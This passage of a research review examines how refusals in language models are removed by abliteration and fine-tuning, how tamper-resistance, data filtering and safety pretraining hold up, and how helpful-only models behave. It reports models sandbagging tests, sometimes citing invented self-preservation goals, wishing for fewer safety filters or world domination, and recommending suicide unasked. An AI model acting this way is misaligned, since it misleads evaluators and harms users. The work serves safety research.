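More directions do not necessarily make a model more robust. Arditi and colleagues removed most refusals by suppressing one direction. If the directions acted as backups for one another, most refusals would have remained. Refusing may instead depend on several directions together, so that suppressing one is often enough to prevent it. There is also some evidence for backups. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that some internal features connected with refusing stay dormant until others are suppressed.

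Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some were safety refusals, such as declining to help with a crime. In others, the model declined because the question was incomplete or assumed that the model had a body. Each kind had its own direction. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and safety refusals were closer to one another than to the rest.

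But adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused nearly all of them. The manner of refusing differed, with some directions producing moral judgments and others producing confusion or a reminder that the model was not human. The researchers conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core, with smaller features that determine the style.

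Removing refusals gave a less uniform result. Suppressing the main safety direction eliminated most refusals on safety grounds, but models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible or addressed to them as if they were people. On a test that mixed all kinds of refusal, directions specific to one kind mostly overturned less than a quarter of refusals, while a direction common to all kinds overturned 70% to 87%. There are many refusal directions, but their overlap accounts for most of the effect, so "the refusal direction" is a useful simplification.

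### Recognizing harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues thought the direction might represent danger. If so, suppressing it might make a model mistake a dangerous request for a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They examined each model at two points in the input, the end of the user's request and the end of the formatting markers that follow it, just before the answer begins.

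The model mistakenly answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones, such as how to "kill" the lights in a room. When it was going to answer a harmful request, its internal activity at the end of the request mostly resembled its activity for other harmful requests. A moment later, the activity resembled that for requests the model accepts. When it was going to refuse a harmless request, the activity first resembled that for other harmless requests, then that for requests the model refuses. The earlier activity appears to reflect whether a request is harmful, and the later activity whether the model is about to refuse.

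That was only a correlation, so the researchers devised a task in which recognizing harm and tending to refuse would lead to different answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Recognizing harm would therefore lead to an agreeable word, while a tendency to refuse would lead to "No". On harmless requests, strengthening the harm pattern made the models switch to "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal pattern generally left the answer at "No". When the researchers pushed against the refusal pattern on harmful requests, the models still answered that the requests could cause harm.

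Zhao and colleagues then trained models to comply, using between 50 and 400 examples. The models began to accept harmful requests that they had not seen in training, but their internal signal of harm hardly changed, which suggests they could still recognize dangerous requests. Some attacks made through conversation also suppressed refusals while the harm signal remained. However, a sufficiently persuasive prompt sometimes made a harmful request register as harmless, so persuasion can change a model's internal assessment of harm more than retraining does.

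The separation is not perfect. When the researchers used the harm signal as a detector, it flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had answered, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. Those two models may have answered many of the requests because they failed to recognize the harm. The experiments also used models far smaller than the largest ones in use in 2026.

### From fragile refusals to shallow values

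The inference from these experiments to a model's values goes roughly like this:

1. Ten examples, or the suppression of one internal pattern, can make a model comply with most harmful requests.
2. A value that the model really had would survive such a small change.
3. The model therefore never had the value, only a habit of refusing.

The second step is the weak one. A change can involve few examples or patterns and still disable something completely. A car with a broken fuel pump won't move, even though its engine may be in perfect order. Refusing a dangerous request takes at least three things: the model has to recognize the danger, the danger has to count against helping, and the model has to produce a refusal. Losing any one of them ends the refusals, so counting refusals doesn't show which one was lost.

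The yoga example suggests that the direction mostly affects the last of these. It is implausible that Gemma acquired a moral objection to yoga when researchers added a pattern to its activity. In effect, it refused first and then supplied a reason to match. If adding the direction doesn't give a model a value, then removing it is poor evidence that the model has lost one. Joad and colleagues' results point the same way. Suppressing the common core also stops a model from declining questions that lack necessary information, and it would be odd to conclude from this that the model had only a shallow grasp of missing information.

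A good reply is that a model can recognize harm without caring about it, just as a locksmith can know that his customer is a burglar and open the door anyway. A language model has to represent harm even to summarize a crime novel or sort complaints. If it still represents harm after its refusals are removed but complies anyway, the person harmed is no better off.

The reply is right that Zhao and colleagues showed that knowledge of harm survives, not that concern does. But this doesn't support the original inference, which needs evidence that the model never had more than a habit. Values would also affect what a model does when there is nothing to refuse, such as whether it lies to its user, adds a warning, or damages something to finish a task. Only tests of such conduct can settle the matter. Arditi and colleagues found no change in their models' behaviour outside refusing, but their tests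 were brief and preliminary.

"Shallow" also means different things in these papers. Qi and colleagues (2024) used it to describe how far into an answer the effect of training reaches. The corresponding finding in the work on directions is that refusal depends on few internal patterns. Neither finding measures how much of a model's other behaviour depends on what it learned in safety training.

The older results may not carry over to newer constraints either. In 2024, Llama-2 began 96% of its answers to harmful test requests with one of two stock phrases, and such a uniform response is easy to target. A constraint that works through partial answers, like GPT-5's, has to shape the content of the whole answer, so it can't be only a preference for certain opening words, though it might still depend on a few internal patterns.

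### Why access to the weights is a stronger test

Someone talking to a model controls only the input text. Everything the model has learned still acts on that text, and the person can produce only internal states that some text would produce. Someone with the weights can hold the same conversations, but they can also remove the standing instructions, write the beginning of the answer, suppress internal activity or retrain the model. They can then measure the result and try again as often as they like, with no company watching. A constraint that survived all this would also survive conversation, but one that survives conversation may not survive these other methods.

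On Llama-2 7B, prompts that people had written to get around safety training succeeded on 0.1% of the 159 harmful requests. Editing the weights raised compliance to 22.6% with the same standing instructions in place and to 79.9% without them. An automated search for a separate attack on each request reached 34.5%, more than the edit achieved with the instructions in place. Much of the advantage of having the weights came from being able to combine the edit with other changes, such as removing the instructions.

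Ordinary text can also affect these internal patterns. Wollschläger and colleagues used an automated search to find additions to a prompt that weakened one of their independent directions, and these additions got past the model's refusals 36% of the time. Research on weights can therefore reveal weaknesses that people may later exploit through conversation.

The test that matters depends on how people can access the model. For an open-weight model, it is the test in which the tester can change the weights, and a low compliance rate in conversation is weak evidence of what a determined user can get from the model. For a closed model that people can only talk to, a test that removes refusals by editing the weights is mainly a warning about what would happen if the weights leaked. A closed model that customers can train, as they could GPT-3.5 Turbo, falls in between.

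The stronger test can show how much effort it takes to remove a model's refusals and how much ability the model loses in the process. It doesn't test sincerity, because a person who can rewrite any number in a model can, with enough effort, turn it into a different model, and its arithmetic or French would survive that no better than its refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found differences of this kind among ten edited models, each tested on 50 harmful prompts. Safety that relied on refusal training alone was among the easiest to remove, while Qwen3 lost none of its refusals.

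## Experiments on constraints that are harder to remove

The models in the removal experiments already had harmful capabilities, so an attacker only had to remove their refusals. Researchers have tried three ways to make this harder: training a model so that later tampering fails, leaving dangerous knowledge out of its training data, and teaching safety during pretraining instead of at the end. Leaving out dangerous knowledge has resisted retraining best, but it works only for harms that depend on specialized facts, and a user can supply the missing facts.

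### Unwilling or unable

Refusal training produces models that know how to cause harm but refuse to do it, like a chemist who refuses to make a poison. Someone might still talk the chemist into it. A model that never had the knowledge is like a person who never studied chemistry, who couldn't make the poison without learning chemistry first.

A model's answers don't always show whether its knowledge has been removed or only suppressed, because a model that has learned to respond with nonsense looks ignorant. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) distinguished the two by training models further on unrelated material. For example, if a model fails a virology test but passes it after training on recipes, it must already have had the knowledge, because recipes contain no virology.

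### Training a model against tampering

Ordinary safety training shapes how a model behaves when its developer releases it. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to shape how it would behave after an attack. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), works like this:

1. Scramble the model's internal activity when it processes text about a dangerous subject.
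2. Simulate an attack by training a copy on such text for up to 64 steps. (Each step is one update to the weights.)
3. Measure how far the copy has recovered, and adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Penalize changes in how the original handles ordinary text.
5. Repeat hundreds of times, with different attacks.

In simplified form, the training minimizes

λ × T + R,

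where T is how far the attacked copies recover, R is the damage to ordinary abilities, and λ is the weight given to resisting attacks. For T, the researchers used entropy, H = −Σ p(w) × ln p(w), which is highest when a model considers every possible next token w equally likely. If an attacked copy's predictions about dangerous text stay close to that state, the attack has taught it nothing, so T falls as entropy rises. An earlier idea was to make the attacker's error as large as possible, but this impeded the simulated attacks only in their first few steps.

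The researchers applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and ran up to 26 attacks on it, usually of 500 steps. They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on expert topics related to weapons, where guessing scores 25%. The scores after attacks are averages.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | Best other method, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
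|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

Protection lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average, and greater resistance came with a greater loss of ability. When the researchers raised λ from 1 to 4, the biosecurity score after attacks fell by 4.7 points, but general knowledge fell by 7.8.

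TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers from the protected model succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. The protected model also scored 6.3 for conversation instead of 8.1. A defence that works for one field of knowledge may not prevent a general readiness to comply with harmful requests.

Failed attacks also left the model worse at other subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues consider that the attacker's problem, but acknowledge that an honest user could ruin the model by accident if some restricted material got into their training data. Training on economics was safe, raising the economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and the biosecurity score only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

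The protection also depended on which attacks the developers had included in training. One kind of attack had defeated an earlier version, raising its biosecurity score to 58.7%. After the researchers trained against that attack, it raised the score to only 29.7%. Developers can evidently fix a weakness they know about, but attackers can still look for others.

### Re-tests and replies

Qi, Wei and colleagues re-tested TAR and an older defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that introduced RepNoise, had reported that a protected Llama-2 model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. In an appendix, it also describes a stronger attack that defeated RepNoise, and notes that results depended heavily on the random seed, the number that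 fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples.

Qi and colleagues repeated the original attacks with the same models, data and software, but shuffled the training examples differently in each of five runs. In two of the RepNoise tests, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. For TAR, they repeated three 1,000-step attacks. The original paper had reported that two of these failed completely and the third brought the biosecurity score to about 45%. Over five runs, each attack brought the score above 60% at least once.

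An attacker can simply try again and keep the best result. If a defence holds in a share q of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − qⁿ.

A defence that holds 70% of the time has an 83% chance of failing at least once in five attempts. Averaging over different attacks can also mislead. The original paper averaged over 28 attacks, but only two used a common form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources and largely broke the protection. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst case matters more for security than the average.

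Their other results concern what TAR had done to the model:

- The knowledge was still there. Further training on the material that TAR was supposed to leave alone largely restored the biosecurity score. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back many harmful answers.
- The wording of the test mattered. On the first released version of the biosecurity model, putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the score from about 25% to over 45%.
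- The damage was wider than it had seemed. The second version scored 4.8% on school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model, and often gave nonsensical answers to questions such as "What is microbiology?"
- Other refusals got weaker. On one test of harmful requests unrelated to the restricted knowledge, compliance rose from 4.3% to 18.8%.

Tamirisa and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper, the source of the figures in the table above. They found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities contained a lot of the restricted material. After they cleaned the data and retrained the model, the weakness to chat formatting disappeared, as Qi and colleagues confirmed. Tamirisa and colleagues also traced the unstable results partly to a fault in widely used training software. The fault had overridden their choice of seeds, so they had tested only on orderings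 of the data used in training. After correcting it, they too saw results vary at 1,000 steps, but the protection was consistent for 500.

This reply explains the errors and narrows the claim. The first version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the revised abstract claims only hundreds of steps. The reply doesn't settle whether TAR removes knowledge or only hides it. The economics result suggests that unrelated training doesn't necessarily restore the knowledge, but Qi and colleagues found training that did. A barrier of 500 steps is also low, because anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run a few thousand more.

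Work from 2026 supports the same conclusion. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise's harm score under one attack ranged from 15.7 to 44.4 across three seeds. The score of a newer defence, BECON, varied by no more than three points, but under a second attack its average was no better than RepNoise's. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked protected models without fine-tuning them. Simple, well-known attacks raised the success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* notes more generally that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity more easily than they can retrain it, so resistance to retraining is only part of tamper resistance.

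Qi and colleagues compare assessing a model's tamper-resistance to certifying a safe. One common rating means that a safe will withstand an expert with ordinary burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is of little use to a buyer without the same details.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model has never learned something, an attacker can't uncover that knowledge and has to teach it to the model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological weapons.

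The filter had two stages. The first searched for listed terms and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which let through more than 90% of the data. A small classifier then processed the remaining documents and selected which to remove. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training. In a stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, about one in twelve.

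Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, because models can guess. On the standard biosecurity test, always picking the longest answer would score 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the filtered models scored 33.9% and 34.7%. When the models rated each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered models did no better than chance.

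This also makes missing knowledge a less likely explanation for TAR's low scores. A model that lacks the knowledge but can still guess should do better than chance on the full test, as the filtered models did with about 40%. TAR's biosecurity model scored 28.1% on a test from the same collection. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the finding that TAR disrupts a model's answers without removing its knowledge.

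Filtering did not clearly reduce performance outside biology. With the classifier in use, the filtered model scored 44.7% on general knowledge, against 45.7% for the unfiltered model, but it did slightly better on three tests of common sense and reading. Those tests don't measure what a vaccine researcher would lose, which matters because much of the removed material also has peaceful uses.

For the main attack, the researchers trained the models twice through on 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. This took 10,000 steps, about 305 million tokens and some 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences added at the end of training. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it costly and delicate.

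They also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. The filtered models' biosecurity scores didn't change, as one would expect if the knowledge was missing. The main rival defence, circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working. By the test that Qi and colleagues proposed, circuit breaking had only suppressed an ability that the filtered models lacked.

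Even so, 10,000 steps is not much training. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training material. The developers of the biosecurity test and its documents reported spending over $200,000 on their whole set of weapons-related tests and data, and truly dangerous data would probably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of such data an attacker would need.

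The researchers also tried teaching models false biology instead of just leaving them ignorant. They had another AI model rewrite the scientific documents with errors, then added the results to the training data. This was not clearly better than filtering, and it often raised the models' scores. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

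The models in these experiments were small, had no training in conversation and were tested only with multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons. It is still unknown whether filtering would work on a much larger model, which might infer the missing facts from the remaining data.

### Supplying the knowledge again

A language model can use information in its prompt even if that information was absent from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant summary with the question. A user could supply such documents directly or connect the model to a search engine.

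Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped, because the model then handled biological text badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant documents.

How serious this is depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the documents can also read them, so the model may offer little uplift. This is a good argument when the answer is a sentence in a summary, but a weaker one when the user can't understand the papers, or needs help choosing among hundreds of them and combining their methods. The experiment didn't test these harder cases, because its questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the summary. A test of them would have to measure whether a filtered model can explain and apply unfamiliar science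 from documents as well as a model that learned it.

The same ability can be useful in a closed model. A company could train one model without the dangerous material and give verified researchers access to a library that supplies it. The model's weights would then lack the dangerous knowledge, and an external safeguard would control who gets it.

### Building safety in from the start

Pretraining can also teach a model how to respond to harmful material. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, argue that safety added afterwards is brittle because unsafe patterns, once learned, are hard to remove. Their training data combined several ingredients:

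- Filtering. A classifier trained on 10,000 labelled examples screened 600 billion tokens for harmful text.
- Rewriting. The team generated 100 billion tokens of new text by putting harmful web material in a safer context, for instance as a lesson about why something is dangerous.
- Refusals. They turned harmful requests into dialogues in which the request is declined.
- Tags. They added labels to harmful passages, so that the model would learn to recognize such text and could be steered away from it.

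The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues report no loss on standard safety benchmarks, which don't measure general ability. O'Brien and colleagues found that one of their filtered models had similar general ability to an unfiltered one.

The same comparison showed that filtering, which had worked for biology, did not work for harmful conduct in general. Both models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the attackers trained them on 3,900 harmful examples. The filtered model resisted this training only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt full of examples of compliance.

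O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between knowledge and propensity. Facts about a virus are precise and come from a small share of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents lacks the facts. A model doesn't need such facts to be rude or to try to comply with a harmful request. It can learn these tendencies from a few examples, and a model trained on little harmful text may be worse at recognizing what to avoid. This is still a hypothesis, and the experiment tested only filtering, not Maini and colleagues' full recipe.

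### Safety pretraining under abliteration

In October 2025, Agnihotri and colleagues tested how well each ingredient of the training data protected refusals from abliteration. They used six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Maini and colleagues had trained on different mixtures of data, along with four ordinary open models. Each model responded to 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, first unchanged and then with its refusal direction suppressed as it ran. ChatGPT-5 judged whether each response was a refusal.

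| Ingredients in pretraining | Refusals of harmful requests after the edit |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered data | Fell |
| Filtering | Fell |
| Filtering and rewriting | Fell sharply, from the highest starting level of any version |
| Filtering, rewriting and refusals | Fell less |
| Filtering, rewriting and tags | Changed little |
| All four | Changed least, and remained high |

Before the edit, the version with filtering and rewriting refused more harmful requests than any other version, so a test of the unedited models would have ranked it first. It lost many of those refusals after the edit. Adding tags or refusals made its behaviour more durable. Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining ingredients spreads the signs of danger across more of the model's internal activity, so that no single direction controls everything. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure the spread.

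The evidence that refusal training alone is easy to undo comes mainly from the ordinary models, since the two versions trained on refusal dialogues also had filtering and rewriting. Among the larger ordinary models, Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals, and GLM-4 lost some too. Qwen3 was the exception, although earlier work had found its predecessor, Qwen2.5, highly susceptible. Qwen3 may be more robust, or the standard edit may have missed the relevant direction in the model. The researchers applied the same method to every model, whereas an attacker would adjust it until it worked.

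The judging was fairly reliable. Two people labelled the answers that all 20 original and edited models gave to ten of the requests. They agreed on 195 of the 200 answers and matched ChatGPT-5 closely. The models were poor at judging their own answers. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 labelled nearly all answers to harmful requests as refusals, including many that weren't. A developer therefore can't rely on a model to detect that it has stopped refusing.

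But the study used only 50 requests, so a measured refusal rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, and the researchers gave no error bars. Small differences between versions may be due to chance, though the gap between the full recipe and rewriting without tags or refusals is less likely to be. The judge also counted any attempt to comply as a non-refusal, however useless. The edit was the only kind of attack tested, so a model trained with the full recipe might still lose its refusals after a little retraining.

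### Which harms each approach suits

Filtering is most promising for biological and perhaps chemical weapons, where an attacker needs facts that few documents contain. It can do little about fraud or harassment, because these rely on general skills. For example, writing a fake letter from a bank takes the same skill as writing a real one. Hacking is a harder case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so a filter strict enough to prevent attacks could ruin the model for defence.

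When a harm requires no rare knowledge, the constraint has to be a disposition. Helping a leader seize power, for example, would take planning and obedience more than secret facts. Safety pretraining suits such cases better, and the abliteration study gives some reason to think it can make refusals more durable, though the evidence so far comes from very small models. Even a modest improvement could help honest users who don't want to lose a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues consider such protection worthwhile, provided developers don't present it as security against determined attackers.

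Training against tampering could deter people with little skill or computing power, in a field narrow enough for developers to simulate the likely attacks. But the model would lose considerable ability, and even Tamirisa and colleagues expect that attackers can eventually get around the training.

Filtering can also limit what someone gains by stealing a helpful-only model. If a developer builds that model from the same filtered base as the public assistant, both lack the knowledge that was filtered out. Durable refusals don't offer this protection because a helpful-only model has no refusals to preserve. When the developer tests the filtered helpful-only model before release, a low score would reflect a real lack of knowledge, but only a test with documents and search available would show what an attacker could do with the model.

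## How models behave once refusals are gone

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that most models without refusals differ from ordinary assistants in more than their answers to harmful requests. Some give dangerous advice in reply to harmless questions, many agree with a user's delusions, and some apologize for harmful answers they have just given. How much a model changes depends on how its makers removed its refusals and whether they also trained it to have a consistent character.

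### Five models without refusals

Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026) ran the broadest set of tests, reported in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, while working within two research programmes, MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. They tested helpful-only versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two open-weight models, Jinx-32B (a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) and an abliterated version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

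| Behaviour | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| Harmful or power-seeking answers to harmless questions | Jinx, often; Sonnet 4, rarely; abliterated Qwen3.5, to some extent |
| Leftover refusals | Sonnet 4.5, often; Opus 4.5, sometimes |
| Regret after a harmful answer | Jinx and Sonnet 4.5, often |
| Agreement with a user's delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and abliterated Qwen3.5 |
| Compliance despite an instruction to refuse | Most of the five |
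| Deliberate underperformance | Opus 4.5, much more than its ordinary version |

The harmless questions came from the 2025 study that discovered emergent misalignment. In that study, GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Jinx's answers recommended dangerous or criminal acts, expressed a wish for world domination and occasionally cited invented instructions to "ignore human laws and values". The wishes in helpful-only Sonnet 4's answers were mostly for fewer restrictions or safety filters, so that it could help users better.

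The wishes Sonnet 4 expressed are milder than Jinx's, but they are a natural result of anti-refusal training. A model rewarded for complying may come to treat anything that prevents compliance as an obstacle. Khursheed and colleagues think such a preference could be very dangerous in a highly capable model. It also suggests that a model trained purely to comply might still pursue things its user had not asked for. But a wish expressed in a chat is weak evidence of what a model would do with real access to a company's systems.

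Leftover refusals and deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) would both lower a helpful-only model's score in a weapons test, but sandbagging is harder to notice. To test for sandbagging, the researchers gave models simple arithmetic along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal in their standing instructions. Ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary versions, or less.

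The experimenters gave Opus 4.5 a motive to underperform, so the result doesn't show that it would do so in an ordinary weapons test, where nobody gives it one. The result may even reflect obedience, because the model was following the goal in its instructions. Still, a developer who uses such a model to measure danger has to check its reasoning as well as its score.

Obedience does not fully explain how these models behave. Most of the five models followed other instructions but still helped with harmful requests when their standing instructions told them to refuse. The training seems to have broken their ability to refuse instead of putting it under the user's control, so a company that starts with a model without refusals may be unable to restore limits by instruction. In 2024, however, the usual instructions for the abliterated 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model were enough to prevent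 most harmful answers.

Training a model never to decline can apparently also make it less likely to question a false or absurd belief. A model that agrees with delusions affects people who have no bad intentions. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something else, ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy, while many helpful-only models just answered the question.

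Removing refusals can also mislead, because an "uncensored" model can be as censored as the original, but less openly. In the discussion under their post, the researchers reported that Alibaba's ordinary Qwen3.5 refused or gave the Chinese Communist Party's view on 93.5% of questions about subjects the party considers sensitive, and that 72.5% of its answers gave the party's view. The abliterated version stopped refusing, but 96.5% of its answers gave the party's view. The helpful-only Claude models censored no more than 6.7% of their answers.

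### What anti-refusal training contributes

The makers of the five models have not published how they trained them, so researchers can't tell from the tests what caused the faults. Khursheed and colleagues therefore trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, and added mathematics problems to preserve ability. The resulting models had many of the same faults. They showed some emergent misalignment, which generally grew during training, and very often expressed regret when asked about their harmful answers. Haiku's misalignment was subtle and often involved expressing a wish for greater capabilities.

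Further training of any kind might have had these effects, so the researchers repeated the example-based stage with the same amount of harmless data in place of the harmful answers. The resulting models rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious emergent misalignment. This is good evidence that the harmful answers mattered. The control covered only the example-based stage, so it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

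The tone of harmful answers may matter as well as their content. The researchers had three different models write harmful answers to the same requests, and kept only those that a judge considered harmful. Training on the three sets produced different amounts of emergent misalignment. A commenter on the post described a week of similar experiments, in which plain instructions in a neutral tone produced much less misalignment than obedient or enthusiastic answers. Requests about ordinary crimes such as drug-making caused most of the misalignment, and adding requests about torture or genocide did not increase it. The comment gives no data and needs checking, but it suggests a plausible explanation for the researchers' result. Training on enthusiastic answers may teach a model to act like a willing accomplice in general, because those answers convey more about the speaker's character than dry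 instructions do.

Ordinary safety training may also offer some protection after its refusals have been removed. Anti-refusal training often led to more emergent misalignment in base models, which had never had safety training, than in finished assistants. Yet after training only on harmless mathematics conversations, some base models generally followed instructions but often refused harmful requests.

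### Emergent misalignment at OpenAI

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had already measured misalignment in OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o. OpenAI's researchers asked the model 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Wanting more power did not count by itself, so most of Sonnet 4's wishes would not have been classed as misaligned.

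Even before any training on bad examples, 7% of the helpful-only model's answers were misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked a harmless question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unrequested insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The model had learned to answer requests for insults and self-harm instructions, and had begun to produce such material unasked. Its answers were otherwise mostly normal, so the fault was narrower than Jinx's.

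The team then trained the helpful-only and safety-trained versions of GPT-4o on wrong answers in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. Both became broadly misaligned to a similar degree, so safety training gave no clear protection against imitating bad examples. The team also trained both versions of OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. In this case, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

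The researchers suggest that a model's initial behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers. If it almost never writes something malicious, the grader can rarely reward malice. As an invented example, suppose malicious answers make up 1 in 10,000 of one model's attempts and 7 in 100 of another's. In 1,000 attempts from each, the grader will probably see none from the first model and about 70 from the second. This would also make helpful-only models risky starting points for further reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train many of their most capable systems.

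Training on harmless data did not always reduce misalignment. Helpful-only GPT-4o's misalignment score fell or stayed about the same after training on correct answers written by a model. But it rose to as much as three times its original level after training on some harmless material written by people, mostly because the model showed more of the same narrow faults. OpenAI's team did not know whether this was specific to their model. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 200 harmless examples, however, the second step removed the emergent misalignment completely.

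Inside GPT-4o, researchers found a pattern of activity they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it in misaligned models suppressed their bad answers. After training that rewarded insecure code, helpful-only o3-mini sometimes adopted a "bad boy" character in its written reasoning. These results support the idea that a model can learn a character from narrow examples. But the results came from training on wrong answers, and nobody has shown that anti-refusal training works through the same pattern.

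*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) analyzes more than a million answers and finds that models trained on insecure code master the task before they become misaligned, so stopping early can prevent the problem. Consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. The advice to stop early fits Khursheed and colleagues' finding that misalignment generally grew during training. The size threshold fits the evidence less well, because Jinx has only 32 billion parameters and was often egregiously misaligned. Answering harmful requests may be closer to general bad conduct than writing insecure code is, so a smaller model could generalize from it.

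### Training a helpful-only character

Anti-refusal training teaches a model to answer harmful requests, but not what kind of assistant would do so. Khursheed and colleagues therefore wrote a constitution, a document describing a coherent helpful-only character. They trained one set of models on conversations about the constitution as well as the usual examples of compliance. They trained another set on the same kinds of data plus invented documents based on the constitution, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning.

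Both kinds of training reduced most of the faults while keeping compliance high:

- Emergent misalignment and expressions of regret became less common.
- The models were better at refusing harmful requests when their standing instructions told them to.
- The Qwen models gave fewer censored answers.
- Agreement with delusions remained common, even though the training included material meant to prevent it.

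The models trained on synthetic documents very rarely expressed regret, and instead wrote that they had no feelings or ethical qualms about their answers. They also sandbagged significantly more than ordinary models and the other helpful-only models. In their reasoning, they wrote that doing well at the arithmetic would hinder their assigned goals. Some occasionally sandbagged even without an assigned goal, after inventing one such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of what they had learned.

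The documents made the model's character more consistent but made the model less reliable in tests of dangerous abilities, which are what developers keep such models for. The version trained only on conversations and compliance may be better for those tests, although its character seemed less consistent. Haiku's reasoning often cited the constitution by name and contained reminders that it had no reason to refuse, while the document-trained version hardly mentioned the constitution.

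Training could also have hidden the misalignment without removing it. To test whether harmful requests triggered it, the researchers gave the models such requests and then asked them questions about power. The document-trained models' misalignment rose slightly but stayed well below that of other helpful-only models. Informal searches for other triggers found none that worked consistently. The models behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first, and even the document-trained Haiku often described itself as harmless when asked how its developers had trained it. So complying with harmful requests doesn't make these faults inevitable, but avoiding them takes deliberate work that makers of free downloadable models have little reason to do.

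### Retraining compared with abliteration

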